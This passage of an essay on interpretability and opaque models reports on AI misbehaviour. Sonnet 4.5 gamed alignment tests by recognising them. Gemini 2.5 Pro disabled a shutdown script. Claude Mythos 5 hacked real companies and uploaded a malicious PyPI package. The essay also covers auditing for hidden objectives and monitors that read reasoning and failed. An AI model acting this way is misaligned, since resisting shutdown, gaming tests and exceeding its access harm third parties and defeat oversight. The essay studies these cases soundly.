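They manage this partly because the parts repeat. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits and a carry, and produces a digit and a new carry. A common design uses 28 transistors. A row of 64 such adders can add 64-bit numbers with 1,792 transistors, and the only new thing to learn is that each adder passes its carry to the next. Memory repeats even more. A chip usually stores each bit of its fast memory in six transistors, so one megabyte takes about 50 million transistors, all in copies of the same small cell.

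Engineers can also ignore one layer while they work on the next. The voltages in a chip are never exactly 0 or 1, but each logic gate pushes its output back towards one of the two, so small errors don't build up. A programmer who adds 3 and 5 doesn't have to think about voltages. No engineer needs to know every part, because a team can share the work.

So people can understand something too large for any one person to examine in full. But engineers built the chip in layers, while no one kept the parts of a trained network separate. A transformer's blocks have the same layout but different weights, so explaining one block doesn't explain the next. Such layers are also hard to identify for anyone who doesn't already know what they are, as Jonas and Kording found with the much smaller chip they studied.

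Even a small network can be hard to understand. In Henry's example, the worm *C. elegans*, a person could look at all 302 neurons in an afternoon and still not know what the wiring does. The network that adds modulo 113 is a clearer case, because researchers had every number in it. They still needed almost two years after the first account of its procedure to explain how the neurons carry it out.

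Size therefore prevents people from understanding a network by tracing every calculation by hand, and it makes any complete explanation laborious to produce. It doesn't determine whether a shorter description exists, which depends on how much of the network repeats and whether people can understand one part without the rest.

### What happens as models grow

inneratom-ai measured how one part of the job grows. Goodfire had switched off most of the neurons in a single model on each token and raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai used that 2.9% as a fixed budget for 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within it.

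In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was about twenty times higher. The same thing happened, less strongly, in the other three families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Increase per tenfold growth in parameters |
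|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

The last column is a conversion that assumes steady growth, since the families cover such different ranges.

On a typical token, a human reader can ignore nearly four-fifths of the largest Gemma model's neurons, compared with about three-fifths of the smallest model's. Even so, at one minute per neuron, going through the neurons needed for one token would take a person about 29 eight-hour days for the smallest model and almost 600 for the largest.

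OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model needs fewer neurons than Granite's 2-billion-parameter one, so something besides size, in the design or training, must also make a large difference.

Some of the increase may also come from the budget, which allows a model's loss to rise by 2.9%. That is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a better model with a loss of 2. Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact is also more demanding than explaining one behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects, and the 23-model test doesn't show whether small sets like that also grow.

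The test gives another reason for caution about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends them. But when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

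### Is a full explanation the wrong goal?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers should stop expecting to explain large networks from the bottom up. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

One argument starts from the study of complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect each other weakly and the whole behaves in ways that a few parts would not. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't explain many of their own choices either. The explanation for why a driver picked one parking space over the one beside it, for example, may be too long to give.

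The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that if a paragraph could explain the model, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Finally, they call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023 DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handled one task, and the resulting explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

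The argument about length leaves out explanations longer than a paragraph but shorter than a terabyte. Engineers don't have a one-paragraph explanation of the H100 either. A gigabyte of text, a thousandth of a terabyte, would fill roughly a thousand long books. Nobody would read it all, but people could look things up in it. Networks can also be much bigger than their task requires. The modular-addition network used about 227,000 parameters for a procedure that fits on a page, although language is harder than addition.

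*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the opposite assumption, that networks contain implicit explanations people can extract and understand. It wasn't written as a reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, and neither side can yet show that its assumption holds for a whole language model.

Their point about unusual cases is the hardest to answer, but it also counts against the method they prefer. Representation engineering is a top-down method that studies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons, and they have used it to change models' behaviour. A coarser description like this normally leaves out more exceptions. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they want to forecast averages, but a safety researcher may be worried about one conversation in a million. Researchers have sometimes used detailed explanations to predict exceptions. Gao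 and colleagues, for example, worked out from a circuit that long lists would make their model close brackets wrongly.

The record has also improved a little since May 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott list "unlearning", which means making a model lose dangerous knowledge, among the successes of their approach. Shone and Dunlap tested several families of unlearning methods on a set of cybersecurity questions and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining individual neurons helped them see how. Anyone looking only at the models' lower scores could easily have thought the knowledge was gone.

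CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the deep source of confusion is the lack of a clear account of a network's units of computation, rather than size. Without one, researchers can't easily say where one circuit stops and another begins, even in networks small enough to draw on a napkin.

### Too many explanations for one network

Suppose we add two neurons to the exclusive-or network. P comes on when only the first input is on, and Q when only the second is. The output neuron now gets half of its signal from A and B, and half from P and Q:

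P = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
Q = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
Output = ReLU(0.5·A − B + 0.5·P + 0.5·Q)

One researcher deletes P and Q, and another deletes A and B:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Full network | Without P and Q | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both smaller networks get every case right if any output above 0.25 counts as a yes. The first researcher reports that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. The second reports that it checks separately for each case in which only one input is on. Each researcher has found a circuit that does the whole job but has described only part of the network.

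In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for this problem. They call it a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the evidence is enough to determine a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network. Of these, 85 made no mistakes.

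Next they tried to explain each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, by treating some of its activations as 0 and the rest as 1. They could often split the activations in more than one place. Neuron A in the example takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Splitting between 0 and 1 makes it detect "at least one input is on", and splitting between 1 and 2 makes it detect "both are on". Some readings failed because they didn't fit the rest of the circuit, but an average of about 536 per circuit survived, more than 45,000 in total.

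The team also worked in the other direction, starting with just two possible algorithms and searching the network for activations that matched their steps. A match was perfect if editing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as editing the matching activations. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

The problem was worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, possibly because each neuron then had to help compute more of them. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but the number levelled off after four functions.

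Méloux and colleagues doubt that everyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that works.

But rival explanations of a network sometimes make different predictions. In the example above, deleting B alone makes the full network answer yes when both inputs are on, which the researcher who had dismissed A and B as irrelevant would not expect. More tests can therefore eliminate some explanations, as happened with the permutation networks. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

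The networks are tiny, and the researchers considered only logic gates as explanations, so the counts can't be carried over to a language model. Still, it would be odd to assume without evidence that the problem goes away in larger networks. When the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Letting AI do the reading

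A person can't examine millions of neurons, but AI agents can. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Agents wrote and tested the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's November paper.

The informal project *Neuron Persona Library* shows how quickly a network's neurons can be examined one by one. It turned each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 turned up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted and labelled the replies.

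The project's page says that "No human has checked them" and that when a neuron is pushed hard, about a third of replies change if the computer merely processes them in different batches. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in repeated runs. A reply to one question is still weak evidence of what a neuron normally does, because it comes from forcing the neuron far from its usual activity.

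People can judge how accurate the labels are by checking a random sample. If they check 100 labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the labels are wrong. A sample of 100 is enough for this whether the network has a million neurons or a billion. But 3% of the poles in Qwen3-32B would be about 98,000, and a random sample of 100 would probably miss a dangerous mechanism that involves only a few poles.

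Goodfire can check more because a second model does the judging. But a description that lets a model predict a neuron's activity, as in Tigges and colleagues' tests, might be less useful to a person. Automated descriptions can also miss what a neuron does, as Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows.

Even good checks don't ensure that anyone understands the result. In *J-space, open models*, Elie presents six experiments on how the middle layers of open models influence their output. Elie says everything on the page except the introductory message is "vibe coded", meaning an AI wrote it. Claude Fable helped choose the experiments and ran them almost by itself. Elie, who is "not an expert in this domain", spent some time going through the results with it. The page includes a prompt that readers can paste into their own agents to have the figures explained.

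This is honest, and as Elie says, the experiments probably wouldn't exist otherwise. But an agent could run the experiments, write them up and explain them to the reader without any person being able to predict the next result. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they have learned something.

### Teaching grandmasters

One team has done this with some of the best chess players in the world. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

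The researchers compared the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along worse lines, and looked for a direction that separated the two. They then checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

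Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
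| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. On puzzles testing this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

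The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although people at this level already do that. The scores might also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

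The grandmasters never got a definition of any concept, and Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. The players seem to have gained some ability to predict AlphaZero's choices. That counts as understanding by the prediction test, but it tells them very little about how the network computes its moves.

That may be enough in chess, but scientists usually want more. Amodei writes that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand and "don't impart biological insight", though he thinks interpretability has begun to help. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the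 "dystopia of future science", because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles.

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, now concentrates on teaching people at least some of what networks have learned. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a physicist who could pick the right answer but couldn't explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied. Krenn hopes that tools, perhaps AI ones, will break networks' solutions into manageable parts. Engineers can do that with a chip because they built it in parts, but nobody yet knows how often a network's solution to a physics problem can be divided as cleanly.

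## Is it reasonable to work with models that nobody understands?

Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain, while physicists may see an unexplained solution as a failure. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that hospitals shouldn't reject an accurate diagnostic program just because nobody can explain its answers.

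London also thinks that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible mechanism, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

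London wants regulators to limit each such program to particular tasks, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions after trials.

### Accuracy first

Statisticians were having a similar argument when few researchers worked on neural networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. Members of one assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a weighted sum, and draw conclusions from the weights that fit best. Members of the other treat nature as a black box and accept any program that predicts well on data not used to build it.

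Breiman, who had spent 13 years as a consultant, put 98% of statisticians in the first culture. He thought it led them astray because their conclusions were about the formula, and could be wrong if the formula matched nature poorly.

To show what readable models cost, Breiman compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. A random forest takes a vote among many such trees, perhaps a hundred, and nobody can easily say why the vote went the way it did. These are the shares of new cases that each got wrong:

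| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Recognising letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests an F, but still recommended random forests. He wrote that the soundest path is to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand ...".

So Breiman was only postponing understanding. He also doubted that readable models provide as much of it as people think. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard readable method got 17.4% of cases wrong, and judging by its weights, two of the 19 measurements mattered most. When Breiman used only those two, the error rate rose to 22.9%, so the weights were a poor guide to which measurements the prediction needed.

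Sutton (2019) argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more and more computation eventually did better. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and many computer-chess researchers were dismayed because people don't play that way.

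Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His history is good evidence about how to build a capable system, but much weaker evidence about whether people can study the system afterwards. For example, researchers found rotation in the network that adds modulo 113, although nobody had built it in.

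Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, asked in 2019 when scientists and engineers should accept a black box. One of the three situations she described is when mistakes do little harm. Her colleagues spend long hours outlining objects in images of materials, and the time a network saves them far outweighs the harm of a few wrong pixels. Another is when the black box gives the best results available, as when a network helps radiologists find cancers.

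In her third situation, people get an idea from the network. Researchers had trained a network to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found that a network could also distinguish men's retinas from women's. No one had noticed a difference before, so they began to look for one.

Holm did not think a black box could explain why a bridge collapses. She also warned that her argument assumes users can work out the consequences of mistakes, which is hard if the system is biased or has blind spots. Her first two situations therefore depend on somebody knowing how often the network fails and how badly. The third depends much less on this knowledge, because people then check the idea themselves.

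### Letting the network suggest and people prove

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, bases a full defence of using opaque models on this last point. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how someone arrives at a claim and what justifies it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and nobody needs to understand the dream if experiments support the hypothesis. Duede argues that scientists can use a neural network in the same way, as a source of hypotheses to test.

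One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric measurements and also by algebraic ones, including a whole number called the signature. They suspected a connection between the two but didn't know what it was. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so they concluded that there was a connection to find.

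They then measured how much each input affected the network's error, and three of the geometric quantities stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They found knots that broke the first version of their guess, corrected it, and proved that some constant *c* makes this true for every knot *K* of the kind they were studying:

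|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

Here σ is the signature, vol measures the size of the space around the knot, and inj measures roughly how narrow that space gets. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would be true even if the network had been wrong about every knot.

In Duede's other case, a network learned to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network scored the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. Scientists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, and could now build them into a theory and test it in the usual ways.

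This is the strongest version of the case for accepting ignorance, because it gives up no rigour, but it is also the narrowest. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as the finding or base an important decision on it. A doctor who acts on a network's diagnosis has no proof to check afterwards, and neither does a company that lets a language model run its software.

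### Was machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht received a prize at NIPS, a leading AI conference, for a paper that had stood the test of time. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi said in his acceptance speech (Synced, 2017). He argued that researchers were collecting tricks without knowing why they worked. He complained that they were applying "brittle optimization techniques to loss surfaces we don't understand", as quoted in a forum thread, *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017).

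Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared complaining that deep learning lacked a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being one of the physicists who later explained it.

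LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, partly because nobody could prove that training them would reach a good solution. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Later work supports much of what each of them said. People had trained networks for decades before Jeremy Cohen and colleagues discovered the edge of stability in 2021, so Rahimi was right that researchers did not understand their networks' loss surfaces. But the theorists made this discovery by studying networks that already worked, which is the order LeCun described. LeCun's argument also implied that theory would catch up, which it has only partly done.

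A comparison with cryptography is less favorable to LeCun. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory post by a teacher of cryptography, likens cryptography before Claude Shannon's mathematical theory to alchemy. People could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant ship, but they had no such check for a cipher, because a message that looks like nonsense to its sender may be easy for an enemy to read. Using a technology before anyone has a theory of it is fairly safe when its failures are obvious, but much less safe when they are not.

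Rahimi was asking for less than LeCun's reply suggests. According to *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. Removing parts this way is ablation applied to the algorithm instead of the trained network, and it doesn't require a theory of why the algorithm works. Rahimi thought AI had become too important to society for people to develop it carelessly.

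### Asthma and pneumonia

Trials and test data show only how a program performs under test conditions. The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, is the standard example of how relying on such results can go wrong. Rich Caruana and colleagues decided against using their neural network even though it predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives.

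Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and 5% of them die. Without intensive care, 20% would die. Of the other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A program trained on the hospital's records will learn that asthma patients are at lower risk, and more records from the same hospital will confirm it. If the hospital then uses the program to decide who needs intensive care, asthma patients will stop getting it, and deaths per 1,000 of them will rise from 50 to 200.

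Using the program changes the conditions that made it accurate, so testing it on old records cannot reveal the problem. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see, which let them correct the weight for asthma.

London doesn't accept that this shows a need for interpretable models. He argues that the network had learned to predict who would die given the usual care, and did so correctly. The hospital could use those predictions to find patients who need more than the usual care, for example. But choosing who should get intensive care is a question about causes, and London would not allow the network to be used for that without a separate trial. He adds that interpretable models can encourage misuse, because people who can read a rule tend to assume it describes a cause.

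His distinction is correct, and a trial of the network in actual use would have exposed the danger, but some asthma patients in that trial would have gone without intensive care. Reading the rule takes less work and hurts nobody. It also helps people find rules that no one suspects. A doctor looking down a list of weights can be surprised by the one for asthma, whereas someone testing a black box has to think of checking asthma first.

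London's safeguard is also hard to apply to a language model. A program that predicts pneumonia deaths has one task, and a hospital can approve it for that task. People use a single language model for thousands of tasks and keep thinking of new ones.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stricter conclusion than Caruana. ArnoldIT's *Why Black Boxes in Smart Software?* (2020) quotes Rudin and Joanna Radin urging people not to use black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless no interpretable model can be constructed" that is equally accurate. They suspect that such a model may always be possible and that "we just have not been trying".

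Breiman's results are mixed on whether accurate models have to be hard to understand. He believed accuracy and simplicity conflict, and in recognising letters, a decision tree, which people can read, made more than three times as many mistakes as a random forest. On the diabetes data, however, the gap was about one percentage point. He also found that many different models often predict equally well. When he trained one small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. If a problem has that many good solutions, some of them may be easy to understand.

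The aftershock study gives Rudin some support too. Once scientists knew which three quantities to look at, they could account for almost everything the network did, so a short formula might have done nearly as well. But they needed the network to find out which quantities mattered.

Nobody has built an interpretable model that comes close to the leading language models in performance. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers come closest, but they need far too much computation to compete. Rudin and Radin's rule allows for this by making an exception where no equally accurate interpretable model exists. The rule still matters for decisions about parole, loans or hospital beds, which don't require a language model and often rest on a few dozen facts about a person.

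People may also have reasons to choose the less accurate model. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer the charge of "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is reason enough for designers to build them. An accurate program doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

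### Does looking inside add anything to testing?

Even if nobody can build a readable language model, people can test unreadable ones from outside. mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that this is enough. According to the post, explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense", so auditors should test whether an algorithm harms people instead of asking how it works. The post adds that engineers should work out how to fix the algorithm, and that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest.

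This is good advice for a program that scores loan applications. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, and the program will process them like any others. But a language model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so it may respond differently when tested.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Smith and colleagues note that the edit only partly removed the awareness, so the true figure could be higher.

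Here the outside test had failed, and changing the model's internals partly repaired it. The need for such repairs is growing. In April 2026 Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Claude Mythos Preview seemed even more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview included a section on the model's internals, as did its next report, on Claude Opus 4.7.

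In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues staged a contest that compared different kinds of access more directly. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to say whatever a reward model (a second model that grades answers during training) would score highly, even where that meant exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Four teams who did not know about this objective then looked for anything worrying about the model.

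Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, uncovered the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to get the model to reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find the objective.

The result favours looking inside the model, but it is hard to say by how much. Only one team lacked access to the model's internals, and the other three also had the training data. That data can help a lot when researchers have planted an objective, because it includes some of the documents they used to plant it. If a model picked up an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might contain no such evidence.

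### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, Smith and colleagues used the Sonnet 4.5 case as a main example when they announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The edit had required very little understanding. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

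The team regretted how it had spent much of 2024. It had been improving sparse autoencoders and measuring progress by how accurately they copied a model's activations, without knowing how accurate a copy had to be for anyone to learn from it. The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders for tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It now wants every project to have a "proxy task", an objective test connected to a real safety goal, and researchers to try the simplest methods first.

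One of its own investigations shows how much simple methods can explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it was informed that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought but did not examine its activations. The chain of thought suggested confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

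Critics worry about what this approach will leave out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on every task, only research that scores well will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. One commenter on the announcement asked whether Newton or Darwin could have named a practical goal in advance. Nanda, Smith and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and think part of the field should pursue it, but they expect researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it.

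*Balancing rigor and utility* raises a more practical objection. It supports the change of direction but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped measuring what they care about. This had already happened with Sonnet 4.5, whose alignment tests had begun to measure how well it recognized tests. People grew suspicious because a score of 0% was implausibly good, but they might not have been if the score had fallen only to 3%.

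### What did Claude believe?

In 2026 Anthropic changed its mind, partly on internal evidence, about why its models had broken into real companies' systems. The break-ins, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), happened during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the real internet. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated and had apparently attacked real targets by mistake.

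A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* doubted that anyone could know what a model believed from its written reasoning, and asked whether Anthropic had looked at the model's activations. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, in which it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

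The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs that the system was real. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real about 1% of the time.

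Anthropic also replayed the incident from the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing its task, and that it had been reckless.

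Most of this evidence came from experiments on behaviour, although an outsider could not have run them without the full records of the incident. The evidence from inside the model was more limited. One tool produces descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary language, which sometimes include invented details. Another gives only scores for single words. Together they "weakly suggested" that the model was less sure than it claimed. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence.

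DeepMind had also relied on written reasoning, and reached the right answer. Its researchers treated Gemini's reasoning as a hypothesis and changed the prompt to test it. Written reasoning had misled Anthropic, which ran the equivalent experiments only after July.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to catch sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they judged the internet to be simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. A monitor that read the model's activations would not have to rely on what the model says, but the tools for reading activations are still the ones Anthropic trusts least.

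## Do researchers or companies cultivate not knowing?

Anthropic first explained its models' break-ins based on what the models had written, and ran the more revealing experiments only later. It may have been in a hurry, or it may have preferred the milder explanation and stopped there. Outsiders would have trouble telling which, so ignorance alone isn't enough evidence that a company or a field is keeping itself ignorant.

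### Ignorance as a product

The historian Robert Proctor introduced the word "agnotology" for the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance, and in 2008 he and Londa Schiebinger edited a collection of case studies under that title. Proctor's main case is the tobacco industry. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and cigarette makers responded by paying for research and publicity that made the question look open. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo.

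Schiebinger's own case has no such memo. In 1705 the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian reported that enslaved women in Surinam used a plant called the peacock flower to end pregnancies. Europeans shipped the plant home and grew it in their gardens, but knowledge of this use never took hold there. Nobody had to suppress it, because the naturalists, and the officials and merchants who paid them, were looking for other things.

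The tobacco companies kept other people from learning what the companies knew. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who wrote *The Unknowers* (2019), studies "strategic ignorance", which also covers people who avoid learning something because knowing it would make them responsible. A manager who never asks how an employee gets such good results can later truthfully say she didn't know he was breaking the law.

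### Four signs

Ignorance is accepted when people live with it because finding out is hard, costly or unnecessary for the task. It is cultivated when choices, incentives or habits keep it in place although people could reduce it. That difference suggests four things to look for, and each of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign of cultivated ignorance | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| People leave an affordable way of finding out unused | Nobody thought of it, or other work seemed more urgent |
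| Somebody benefits from the ignorance | The benefit is accidental |
| Somebody discourages others from looking | They are protecting trade secrets or security |
| People go on claiming a mystery after evidence has reduced it | The evidence is new or disputed |

The benefit is the weakest sign, because almost any state of affairs benefits someone. Discouragement is stronger, since it takes an act.

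Historians can document all four for tobacco largely because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal records. Outsiders have seen far less of what AI companies say in private, so the fact that no memo about doubt has surfaced is only weak evidence that nobody has written one.

### Papers that don't find out why

In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a critique of their own field. They complained, among other things, that papers often fail to identify why a new method works. A team changes several things at once, reports a better score and credits the most interesting change, even though the gain may have come from more careful tuning of the settings.

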